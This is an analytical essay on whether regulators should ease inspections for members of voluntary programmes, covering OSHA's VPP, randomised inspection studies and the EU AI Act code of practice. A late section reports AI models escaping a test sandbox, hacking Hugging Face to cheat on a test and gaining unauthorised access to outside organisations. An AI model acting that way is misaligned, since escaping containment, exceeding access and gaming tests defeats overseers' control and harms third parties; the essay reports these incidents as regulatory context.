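A site could stay exempt from planned inspections for up to six years while its injury rates were too high, even though its injuries might otherwise have led to an inspection. OSHA acted only once a site's three-year average exceeded the industry's. For small employers, it could use the best three of the past four years, so four years might pass before OSHA acted. The site then had two years to bring its rates down before OSHA asked it to leave.

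OSHA objected to the 13 percent figure, arguing that injury rates are only one of many things it evaluates, that they fluctuate a lot at small sites, and that an above-average rate does not prove a site is failing to protect its workers. It also pointed out that it had followed its own policy for most of the sites with high three-year rates.

Fluctuation is a good objection to judging a site on a single year, since at a site with 50 workers, one injury gives a rate of 2 per 100 and a second doubles it. It is also a reasonable objection to counting the 49 sites with only two bad years, but a much weaker one for the 108 sites with high three-year averages, particularly as OSHA compares members with the highest of the industry's last three yearly averages. Chance also could not easily explain the rate of 10.0 that GAO found at one site. If that site had 50 workers, it would have had 15 injuries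 in three years, compared with three or four at an average site of that size.

OSHA had mostly followed its policy, but the auditors were questioning the policy itself. Although OSHA agreed to reconsider it, the 2026 manual keeps both the three-year average and the two-year plan.

### Late evaluations and unreliable injury figures

Since members have no planned inspections, OSHA depends on its own evaluations to notice when a site gets worse. Two hundred members (11 percent) appeared to be overdue for an evaluation in 2012, by an average of 449 days. OSHA then supplied information missing from its national database, which showed that some of these sites had left the programme or had been evaluated, but 127 members were at least six months overdue. OSHA blamed limited resources, including budget cuts that restricted staff travel in 2013.

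Some evaluations had also been superficial. Between 2000 and 2006, two regions tried shorter reviews that covered only one or two of the four parts of a site's safety system. GAO estimated that almost 10 percent of sites had such a review. OSHA stopped using them after finding that it could not sensibly judge one part without the others.

OSHA did not have a reliable list of members. Its national office and ten regional offices each kept a separate database, and about 5 percent of members were missing from either the national or the regional records. Another 18 entries wrongly listed sites as active. The inspector general noted that such errors could exempt ineligible sites from planned inspections.

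The auditors compared OSHA's national injury figures with its own on-site evaluation reports for 63 members. The rates differed for 43 members, and for 38 (60 percent of the total) they differed by half or more. OSHA said that some of the differences might have arisen because it updated its data after an evaluation.

The comparison does not establish that members were hiding injuries. The auditors do not report whether the national figures were usually too low or too high. OSHA compiled those figures from members' annual reports, but in a separate check of 69 members, the figures for 31 differed from the annual reports by half or more. Some of the errors must therefore have arisen after the members reported. Large percentage differences are also common when the numbers are small. The median member in 2008 had 145 employees, so a single extra injury could raise its rate by half, from 1.4 to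 2.1.

Other evidence suggests that some members reported too few injuries. GAO found one site that had reported an injury rate of zero when OSHA's evaluators put it at 1.7. Some workers at member sites told GAO that managers used the programme's injury requirements to pressure them not to report injuries. In almost 80 percent of the cases GAO reviewed, OSHA's regional offices could not verify the injury rates because they had not obtained the approval they needed to see workers' medical records.

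A serious weakness in the way OSHA awards the exemption is that a site qualifies for VPP partly by recording few injuries, and then avoids the planned inspections that might reveal poor record-keeping. Deaths are much harder to conceal than injuries, so they are a better test of members' safety, but they are too rare to be of much use in judging any one site.

### What the audits cannot show without a comparison group

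Both audits compared members with the programme's standards, not with similar worksites outside it. Having 13 percent of members with high injury rates or serious violations would be a poor result for a programme meant to recognise excellence. But the same figure might be very good for ordinary employers, and the audits do not give the figure for non-members. The 79 citations are also hard to interpret, because they came from triggered inspections and the auditors do not report how many such inspections at member sites found nothing serious.

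OSHA does compare members with their industries. Its latest results, in the *Annual Evaluation of Calendar Year 2024 Injury and Illness Rates*, cover 1,006 fixed worksites outside construction. On average, their injury rates were 53 percent below those of their industries, and their rates of injuries serious enough to keep someone off work or restrict or change their job were 59 percent below. OSHA estimates that these members had 3,605 fewer injuries in 2024 than their industries' rates would predict.

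The estimate does not show that VPP prevented 3,605 injuries, because it compares each member with its industry's average, and sites can normally reach Star only if their rates are already below average. OSHA can also remove sites whose rates rise too far. This selection would produce a gap even if membership made no difference to safety. Luck also contributes, since a site with exactly average risk will have a below-average record over about half of all three-year periods, but luck alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 53 percent. If the injury figures are roughly right, the gap suggests that members really are safer than average, though it is unknown how much of this is due to VPP.

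After GAO recommended an evaluation in 2004, OSHA hired the polling company Gallup to survey members of the federal programme. Only 34 percent completed the questionnaire, and nobody checked their answers. The study also did not account for other influences on injury rates. GAO concluded that it was unreliable. By 2009, OSHA had not compared members with similar sites outside the programme.

The waiting list could have provided a comparison group. In 2012, applications in one region waited an average of 687 days before OSHA began to process them. Sites on the list wanted to join, as approved sites had, and probably had similar records. A difference in later injuries between the two groups would therefore be much better evidence of what VPP achieves. OSHA's records were too poor for this comparison. The national database listed 141 applicants that year and the regional ones listed 152, but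 only 19 appeared in both.

Even a good comparison of injury rates would not show what planned inspections would have found. To find out, OSHA would have to inspect a random sample of members and compare their violations with those at similar non-members. The exemption rules out these inspections unless members agree to them.

From 2000 to 2009, the US Environmental Protection Agency ran Performance Track, a programme that made its members a low priority for routine inspections. According to The Regulatory Review, a study of this "flagship" programme also raised doubts about the value of voluntary efforts.

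### A smaller programme with less frequent checks

VPP membership more than doubled before the audits, from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008, including sites in state-run programmes. OSHA set its regional offices yearly targets for approving new sites, which gave them little reason to be strict about existing ones. Several regional administrators told GAO that further growth would be difficult with the staff they had.

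The federal programme has since shrunk, from 1,720 members at the end of 2010 to 1,398 in June 2019 (OSHA, *Current VPP Statistics*, 2019). The US government's current summary, *Occupational Safety and Health Administration*, puts membership at just over 1,200, with more than 400,000 workers. Fewer than 100 sites apply in an average year. State programmes had another 732 members in July 2019 (OSHA, *Current Federal and State-Plan Sites in the VPP*, 2019).

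OSHA is shrinking too. The Department of Labor budget request for fiscal year 2027 would fund 1,550 full-time posts at the agency, down from 1,797 in 2025, although it would reserve at least $3.5 million for VPP. With fewer staff, OSHA has looked for ways to evaluate its longest-standing members less often. The 2026 manual creates two new distinctions, Elite and Emeritus:

| | Planned inspections | On-site evaluations | Yearly self-evaluation |
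|---|---|---|---|
| Star | None | Every 3 to 5 years | Required |
| Elite (at least 15 years in VPP) | None | Every 7 to 8 years | Required, with extra questions |
| Emeritus (at least 25 years at Star) | Back on the lists | None | Not required |

An Elite site can go eight years without a planned inspection or a scheduled evaluation. OSHA sets stricter requirements for these sites than for other members. For five years in a row, they must have had injury rates below the industry average, no work-related deaths and no serious citations. A site that stops meeting the requirements returns to Star within 30 days, instead of getting several years to improve. This addresses much of the criticism of the six-year rule, at least for Elite sites. But between visits, OSHA would learn of a decline mainly from the site's own injury figures, which were the least reliable part of the programme when auditors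 last examined it.

Emeritus sites leave VPP with an honorary title and give up the exemption, so OSHA puts them back on its inspection lists. OSHA's reason for this arrangement is that these sites may no longer need regular evaluation.

If enough sites accept Emeritus status, planned inspections of them could show what inspectors find at worksites that have been exempt for 25 years. The results would probably make VPP look better than it is, because Emeritus sites also need five years without deaths or serious citations, and sites that want to conceal violations can decline the offer. A high rate of serious violations among Emeritus sites would therefore be strong evidence that the exemption had protected sites that did not deserve it.

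## Studies of what inspections achieve

The harm from exempting a programme member from an inspection depends on what the inspection would have achieved. If inspections do little to improve safety or reduce pollution, a regulator can exempt members without much harm, whether or not they have earned it.

Comparing inspected plants with uninspected ones is a poor way to measure what inspections achieve, because inspectors go to the worst plants. Hanna and Oliva (2010), in *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions*, found that American factories with more frequent air inspections also polluted more. This is presumably because inspectors target heavy polluters, and this targeting can hide a real benefit of inspections. A 2013 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses health research, found the evidence on workplace inspections uncertain and generally of low quality, according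 to Public Health Law Research. The best studies avoid the targeting problem because the workplaces inspected were chosen at random.

### Random inspections of American workplaces

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in high-injury industries that California inspectors had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces they had not picked. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. These estimates are imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals, converted from logarithms, of about 2 to 16 percent for injuries and 8 to 40 percent for costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales, credit ratings or firms' chances of survival.

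The study is not quite a randomised experiment. The researchers did not have the list from which inspectors drew the 409 workplaces, so they built a comparison group by matching on traits such as industry and region. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected workplaces they visited. The U.S. Department of Labor's review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, therefore rates the evidence as "moderate". But the two groups had similar injury levels and trends beforehand, which makes a large bias less likely. The injury figures also came from insurance claims, so they did not depend on what employers chose to report to OSHA.

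The same researchers later obtained the full lists for a national OSHA programme called Site-Specific Targeting, which ran from 1999 to 2014 and selected workplaces with high injury rates. When an area office could not visit every workplace on its list, OSHA's software randomly picked as many as the office could manage. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (those that keep someone off work) over the next five years, a reduction of 9 percent.

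The first result from these lotteries was weaker. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports the analysis that the researchers had specified in advance. Serious injuries fell by 3 percent at workplaces that OSHA picked and by 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries per inspection, at those it inspected. The *p*-value was 0.07, just short of statistical significance.

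Much of the gap between 4 and 9 percent arises because OSHA later inspected many of the workplaces the lottery had not picked. Within four years of the lottery year, it had inspected 78 percent of the workplaces that were picked and 28 percent of those that were not. Over the whole period, the lottery raised the share inspected by an average of about 50 percentage points. In the published study, being picked reduced serious injuries by about 3.5 percent, so a simple correction would put the effect of an inspection at about twice that, 7 percent. The correction is reasonable, but it also doubles the margin of error. The 3.5 percent estimate is about twice its standard error, so it is only just statistically significant.

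Both studies cover dangerous workplaces. Sites on OSHA's two national lists had average rates of 12.8 and 7.0 injuries per 100 workers, compared with 2.3 across the private sector, counting injuries that led to time off, restricted work or a job transfer. The studies therefore do not show what an inspection would achieve at a site with a good record, such as a typical member of the Voluntary Protection Programs. Even if an inspection cut injuries there by the same 9 percent, it would prevent far fewer.

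The finding of no job losses is also an average. Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, linked OSHA inspections to census data on individual plants and found that high fines reduced employment and made closure more likely, while low fines had the opposite effect. This is another reason why relief is worth most to violators.

### Random extra visits in Gujarat

Inspections that a regulator chooses may achieve more than random ones. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. According to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network that runs policy experiments, the researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to more frequent inspection. Each of the 481 was due one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent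 chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. The regulator could not choose which of these plants got the extra visits.

Inspections more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to poor targeting, because the extra visits found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's own visits. The regulator already concentrated on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which might get ten inspections a year, while half of all plants got fewer than one. Most of the extra visits therefore went to plants with less to find. The regulator may also have had little use for evidence of a moderate violation, because its main powers include closing a plant and cutting off its utilities.

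Duflo and colleagues then fitted a model of the regulator's choices to the experimental data. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. This ratio depends on the model, because the experiment did not measure it directly. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

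Contrary to Harrington's model, the worst offenders in Gujarat were more common among the plants the regulator chose to visit. A regulator that can tell roughly which plants pollute can therefore leave many plants alone with little harm. But the Gujarat regulator relied on signs of pollution, and joining a voluntary programme may be a much weaker indication of how much a plant pollutes. Studies of random inspections may also understate the harm from regulatory relief if relief shields plants that the regulator would otherwise have targeted as likely violators.

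### Workplaces just above a cutoff

Besides the lotteries, Site-Specific Targeting allows a comparison of workplaces just above and just below an injury-rate cutoff. OSHA put workplaces on its main inspection list if their rate exceeded the cutoff. For inspections between April 2004 and August 2005, the cutoff was 15 cases per 100 full-time workers in 2002, counting injuries that led to time off, restricted work or a job transfer. A workplace with a rate of 15.1 is probably much like one with a rate of 14.9, but OSHA was far more likely to inspect the first.

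Li and Singleton (2019), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces on either side of the cutoff. Because OSHA did not inspect every workplace above it and did inspect some below it, they divided the difference in later injuries by the difference in inspections:

effect of an inspection = change in injury rate at the cutoff ÷ change in the chance of inspection at the cutoff

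Economists call this a fuzzy regression discontinuity. In a 2017 version of the study, Li and Singleton found that the chance of a planned inspection rose by 22.7 percentage points at the cutoff. They estimated that an inspection led to 1.6 fewer cases per 100 full-time workers, or about 20 percent of the injury rate near the cutoff. This implies that the injury rate dropped by about 0.36 at the cutoff (1.6 × 0.227).

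The method fails if employers can adjust their reported injury rates to stay just below the cutoff. This seems unlikely, because employers reported their injuries before OSHA set the cutoff, and their rates do not bunch below it. Li and Singleton also found that in states where the programme did not operate, neither inspections nor later injuries changed at the cutoff.

The size of the effect is less certain. When Li and Singleton varied the statistical model, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 fewer cases. They also estimated that total recorded injuries fell by about 0.6 per 100 workers, but this effect was not statistically significant. If both estimates are right, minor injuries must have risen by about 1 per 100 workers. Li and Singleton suggest that injuries may have become less severe. Employers could also have begun to classify similar injuries as less severe, which would improve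 the figures without making anyone safer.

In the published version, the effect appears only in the calendar year after the inspection cycle. Johnson and colleagues repeated the cutoff test with their own data, and their results imply that an inspection reduced serious injuries by about 22 percent in the following year. This is more than double their main estimate, which covers five years and a wider range of workplaces. Inspections may therefore have a large effect that soon fades. If so, a regulator would have to keep returning to maintain the improvement, so it would lose little by postponing one visit but more by exempting a workplace permanently.

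### Air pollution after an inspection

The evidence on air inspections comes from a weaker design but is directly relevant to the 33/50 programme. Hanna and Oliva followed about 17,200 factories from 1987 to 2001 and compared each plant's emissions before and after inspections under the Clean Air Act. Air emissions fell by 15 percent on average in the four years after an inspection, with little or no increase in releases to water or land. Plants responded more strongly in industries where cutting pollution is cheap.

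The estimate assumes that nothing else changed at the plant around the time of the inspection. A plant that has just had an unusually dirty year is more likely to be inspected, and its emissions would probably have fallen anyway. The 15 percent estimate may therefore be too high.

Even so, it gives a rough upper estimate of how much relief under 33/50 might have raised emissions. Innes and Sam's average estimate implies that inspectors visited about 5 fewer of every 100 members' plants each year. If an inspection would have led each of those plants to cut its emissions by 15 percent, members' total emissions would have been about 0.8 percent higher in the first year. After four years, if the missed visits were all at different plants, emissions would have been about 3 percent higher.

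If the programme reduced members' emissions by just under 19 percent, as Khanna and Damon estimated for the chemical industry, that reduction would outweigh the small increase in pollution from regulatory relief. If the programme did not reduce emissions, as some later work suggests, relief would have left pollution slightly higher than before.

### Sending inspectors where they prevent the most injuries

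Relief also frees inspectors to visit other workplaces, so its value depends on which ones they visit. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), by the three researchers who conducted the lottery study, gives two reasons why past injury rates are an imperfect guide to where to inspect. A workplace that was dangerous two years ago may no longer be, and the most dangerous workplaces are not necessarily the ones that improve most after a visit.

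Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to test two alternatives. One model predicted how many serious injuries each workplace would have without an inspection, and the other predicted how many of those an inspection would prevent. The researchers trained both models on half of the lottery data and tested them on the other half.

If OSHA had inspected the workplaces where inspections were likely to prevent the most injuries, it could have averted up to twice as many as it did. Inspecting the workplaces where the most injuries were likely to occur would have averted nearly as many. Either approach would have been worth up to $850 million to society over the decade. The second is simpler because OSHA would not need to know how each employer responds to inspection.

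The models predict the number of injuries, whereas OSHA's lists ranked workplaces by injury rate. Suppose one workplace has 50 employees and 12 injuries a year per 100 workers, and another has 500 employees and 8 injuries a year per 100 workers. The first has 6 injuries a year and the second has 40. An inspection that cuts injuries by 9 percent would prevent about 0.5 injuries a year at the first and 3.6 at the second, even though the second has the lower injury rate.

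Inspections of large plants can prevent many injuries even when the risk to each worker is modest, which weakens the case for exempting large programme members on the basis of their low injury rates. This matters for 33/50 and Responsible Care, which both attracted large companies. However, a well-run plant may respond less to an inspection because it has fewer hazards left to fix.

The models' inputs included size, industry, past injuries, complaints and earlier inspections, but not membership of a voluntary programme. Adding membership would be a good test of whether a regulator can learn anything from it that is not already in a plant's record. Researchers could run it for Responsible Care, whose members have stayed on OSHA's lists.

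### Whether the threat of an inspection matters

The deterrence condition assumes that firms respond to the chance of an inspection, including firms that inspectors never reach. Johnson and colleagues found no such response. Workplaces just above the cutoff for OSHA's main list were 31 percentage points more likely to be visited than those just below it, but among workplaces that OSHA did not pick, injuries the following year did not differ between the two groups. Hanna and Oliva found that plants cut their emissions after an inspection but not in response to a higher predicted chance of one. But they also cite an earlier study in which the threat of inspection alone reduced pollution from pulp and paper plants.

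These results suggest that exempting a firm would lose only the benefit of the visits themselves, but they may not apply to firms with a formal exemption. OSHA did not tell workplaces that they were on its list until an inspector arrived, and it usually changed the cutoffs from year to year, so managers did not know about the risk and could hardly respond to it. A firm with a formal exemption knows that no planned inspection is coming, and may behave quite differently.

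### Whether self-regulation depends on inspection

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to find out when those that committed to policing themselves did so. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record.

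Surveillance helps while explicit threats do not, possibly because a firm that makes a promise to escape a particular penalty has what it wanted as soon as the regulator accepts the promise. Regular inspections would give it a continuing reason to keep its word and reassure it that competitors are not cheating. But regulators did not choose at random which facilities to watch, so heavily inspected facilities may have been more reliable for other reasons.

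If surveillance helps firms keep their commitments, relief can undermine the behaviour it rewards. The relief that Toffel and Short found under the EPA's Audit Policy, about one fewer visit every nine years, is probably too small to matter much. The risk is greater when a regulator stops planned inspections altogether.

Older evidence also links OSHA's enforcement to voluntary effort. Pedersen (2000), in *Industrial Responses to Constrained OSHA Regulation*, used two government surveys, from 1972–74 and 1981–83, to measure how many manufacturing plants employed safety and health staff. Pedersen treated hiring such staff as a sign of self-regulation and compared it with OSHA's enforcement in each industry from 1972 to 1979.

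Among plants with fewer than 200 workers, those in industries with more inspections per worker were more likely to have added safety professionals, with a correlation of 0.59. Citations and penalties showed similar correlations. Among larger plants, hiring correlated significantly only with serious violations (0.67) and the size of penalties (0.69). Pedersen suggests that small penalties matter little to a large company.

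These correlations are weak evidence of cause and effect. They come from only 17 industries for small plants and 10 for large ones, and they do not account for other differences between industries. OSHA may have been stricter in dangerous industries, which also had the most reason to hire safety staff. The pattern also did not extend to all kinds of staff, since large plants in industries with more serious violations cut back on consultants who advise on health hazards such as chemical exposure.

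### Moving inspections from members to other firms

No study has randomly assigned regulatory relief among programme members, so estimating its overall effect requires combining separate pieces of evidence. A rough calculation compares the gains and losses.

Suppose 100 members each have one serious injury a year and a 5 percent annual chance of a planned inspection. If an inspection cuts injuries by 9 percent over five years, it prevents about 0.45 injuries at a member's site, compared with 2.4 at the dangerous workplaces that Johnson and colleagues studied. Moving one inspection from a member to such a workplace therefore prevents about two more injuries. Exempting all 100 members frees five inspections a year, and moving them all would prevent about ten more injuries.

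But the exemption applies to all 100 members, including the 95 that inspectors would not have visited that year. The 100 members together have 100 serious injuries a year, so if they become careless without surveillance and their injuries rise by 10 percent, the whole gain disappears. If the chance of a planned inspection was only 1 percent, the exemption frees one visit a year, and a 2 percent rise in members' injuries cancels the gain.

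A regulator could reduce this risk by cutting planned inspections of members without ending them. In the example, it could keep one of the five visits, choose the site at random, and still get most of the benefit of moving inspectors to more dangerous workplaces. Members would know that an inspector might come, and the regulator would gradually learn whether they were keeping their commitments.

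## Relief offered to AI developers and the first months of enforcement

The European Commission has said publicly, in writing, that it will treat AI developers differently depending on whether they sign its code of practice. The EPA, by contrast, denied offering any relief under 33/50, so researchers had to look for it in inspection records. The Commission has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, so there are few records to show whether it treats signatories differently in practice.

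### Binding duties and a voluntary code

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, came into force in 2024. Since August 2025 it has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) summarises these duties. Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Developers of the most advanced models must also address the "systemic risks" these models may pose, such as large-scale harm from cyberattacks or from AI acting outside human control.

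These duties apply whether or not a developer signs the code. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is relevant only to the most advanced models. Developers can use the code to show that they are complying, and those that don't sign can show it by other means.

Following the code does not guarantee that a developer is complying with the Act. In guidelines issued in July 2025, the European Commission (2025) describes the code as a temporary tool for use until official technical standards are ready. The Commission will presume that a developer following those standards is complying unless there is evidence to the contrary (a "presumption of conformity"), but signing the code does not give a developer this presumption.

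The code mostly spells out how to meet existing legal duties, whereas 33/50 asked firms for pollution cuts that no law required. A developer that keeps its commitments under the code is therefore probably also obeying the law. This gives a regulator a better reason to trust members than 33/50 did, as long as it can tell which of them keep their commitments.

### What the Commission promises each group

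The Commission explained its approach in the guidelines and in a question-and-answer document for developers considering the code (European Commission, 2025). The table compares the two groups.

| | Signatories | Non-signatories |
|---|---|---|
| How they show compliance | By following the code | By explaining their own measures, for instance in a comparison with the code's |
| What enforcement focuses on | Whether they adhere to the code | Whether their own measures meet the Act's requirements |
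| Requests for information and for access to models | No stated change | Possibly more, throughout a model's life |
| Measures still missing soon after signing | The AI Office presumes good faith | No equivalent |
| Fines | The Commission can take commitments under the code into account | No commitments under the code to consider |

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, expects to ask non-signatories for more information because it will know less about how they comply. This is a reasonable basis for targeting, but it makes it harder to tell whether the offer to signatories is regulatory relief. Suppose a non-signatory sent the office the same documents as a signatory. If the office asked both companies the same number of questions, it would be responding to what it knew about them. If it still asked the non-signatory more, the signatory would be receiving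 regulatory relief.

The offer is weaker than the exemption OSHA gives members of its Voluntary Protection Programs. The Commission says only that non-signatories "may" get more requests, and it sets no limit on requests to signatories. It can use all its powers against either group. *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) emphasises predictability and a lighter administrative burden rather than fewer checks.

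The Commission meant the presumption of good faith for the early months. It acknowledged that signatories might need time to put every measure in place, particularly for cybersecurity, and said it would not necessarily treat a delay as a broken commitment. The Commission gave up little by being lenient in the first year, when it could not fine anyone. It has not said when the presumption ends, so a signatory could still try to rely on it.

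To sign the code, a senior executive only has to complete a form, and the company can withdraw at any time. If the AI Office rewarded the signature alone, the code would be as poor a signal as a 33/50 pledge. The guidelines instead promise the lighter approach to developers that "adhere" to the code, so the office has to find out who does. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three policy organisations argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them.

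### How the code affects fines

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €300 million. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

Under the guidelines, the Commission may reduce a developer's fine because of commitments it has implemented in line with the code. Article 101 of the Act, on fines, requires the Commission to take account of commitments a developer has "made" in a code of practice, but does not specify whether they should lower the fine. A signatory that kept most of its commitments could reasonably expect a reduction. However, a signatory that promised a safeguard and never built it has arguably behaved worse than a developer that promised nothing, and the article does not clearly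 stop the Commission from treating it more harshly.

Signing the code could lower both a developer's chance of being caught, *p*, and its fine, *F*. If signing cut *p* by 20 percent and *F* by 25 percent, the developer's expected fine, *p* × *F*, would be 60 percent (0.80 × 0.75) of a similar non-signatory's. The Commission has not put a figure on either reduction.

The Commission can fine any developer, even one that follows the code, for ignoring a formal request for information, giving a misleading answer or refusing access to its model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a maximum fine of 1 percent of turnover for these failures, but the official text applies the same 3 percent limit to them.

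### Who signed and who refused

In September 2026, the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, and Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha from Europe. Many of the others are small.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security. It gets no benefit from the code on transparency and copyright, and it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on those subjects.

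Meta refused to sign the code of practice. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the company objected to legal uncertainties and to measures that it thought went beyond the Act. If Meta is right about those measures, signatories accept extra obligations in return for easier supervision, and a company could refuse to sign but still intend to obey the law. The best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are also missing from the list of signatories.

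So many of the leading developers have signed that few are left to compare them with. The non-signatories also differ from the signatories in other ways. Meta, for example, has a long history of disputes with the Commission over other laws, so close scrutiny of Meta would not necessarily be a response to its refusal to sign.

xAI offers a more useful comparison, because it is a signatory for safety but not for copyright. If the AI Office asked xAI about as many safety questions as it asked other signatories but many more copyright questions, a general distrust of the company could not easily explain the difference. However, xAI might simply have a worse record on copyright, and a single company is weak evidence.

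### A small staff with few companies to supervise

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the AI Office's safety unit, which evaluates the most advanced models, had 36 staff in July 2026. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had earlier told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people across that unit and the one responsible for regulation and compliance, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027.

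Christoph considers the AI Office badly under-resourced and cites the policy organisation Pour Demain's recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose AI by 2030. But the office oversees far fewer companies than OSHA does. With 71 staff and a few dozen developers to supervise, it could contact every important developer several times a year.

Researchers would therefore need to measure how thoroughly a developer was scrutinised. They would learn little from whether it received any scrutiny, which was the broadest measure in the studies of 33/50 and Responsible Care. A request for information may be no more than a questionnaire. For an evaluation, however, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access to a model's source code and its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and as much access as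 the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did.

Evaluations of this kind need specialists, and the AI Office has few. If it gives signatories relief, the clearest sign may be that it evaluates their models less often or accepts more limited access to them.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their extra duties. That difference depends on the type of model, not on whether its developer signed the code.

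Virkkunen described the requests two days later in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked leading developers how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave to outside evaluators, and how they monitored the use of their models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules.

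On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies but did not name them. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the questions were mostly about safety and copyright, and MLex reports that the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv describes the 30 as recipients of copyright requests, while the other two reports give a similar number for all requests combined, so it is unclear how many developers received questions about safety.

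Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had sent the copyright requests to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. A developer that talked to the Commission but never published its summary could therefore have received a request. Euractiv does not report how many developers fell into each group.

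Virkkunen also did not describe the recipients as non-signatories. Only 21 companies had signed the copyright chapter, so if more than 30 received copyright requests, at least ten of them had not signed it. This does not show that signatories were less likely to receive a request. Testing that would require knowing how many signatories were on the list and how many non-signatories supply general-purpose models in the EU. A missing summary is also a visible sign of a possible breach, so sending a request because of it is ordinary targeting.

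The safety requests hint more strongly that signatories receive lighter treatment. Virkkunen said that the Commission had not sent them to every developer because it had already been in very close dialogue with some. A company could therefore avoid a formal request by cooperating informally. Signatories may find this easier because they belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. But non-signatories could also talk to the Commission, and Virkkunen did not say which companies had done so.

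### Agents that left their test environments

The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the whole code, show that signing does not prevent scrutiny after a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. They had used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

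The companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Uuk reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

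This sequence follows the AI Office's stated method. The Commission page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the first tool of choice, followed by formal powers if the dialogues are not enough. Starting with voluntary documents is therefore not necessarily a favour to signatories.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

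A formal investigation would not necessarily lead to a fine. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and it can close the case if it finds no grounds for a penalty. Christoph notes that the Commission opened several cases against large online platforms soon after the Digital Services Act, another EU law, began to apply to them, but that none led to a fine in the first year.

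The AI Act may also not cover what happened. It exempts research activities, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers testing before release. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission dropped the case because of the exemption, OpenAI and Anthropic would avoid a penalty for a reason that applies equally to non-signatories, so the lack of a penalty would not by itself be evidence of regulatory relief.

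Meta could provide a comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic, because MLex lists models from all three companies among those involved in recent hacking incidents. If the incidents were similar, the Commission's treatment of Meta would show how it responds to a non-signatory in the same position. The reports of the October requests and the planned investigations name only OpenAI and Anthropic. This appears to be the opposite of relief for signatories, but Meta's incident may have been less serious, or the Commission may have contacted it without saying so.

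### Why so few cases cannot establish relief

The distinction between planned and triggered inspections can be applied to the AI Office's work, although some of its actions are hard to classify.

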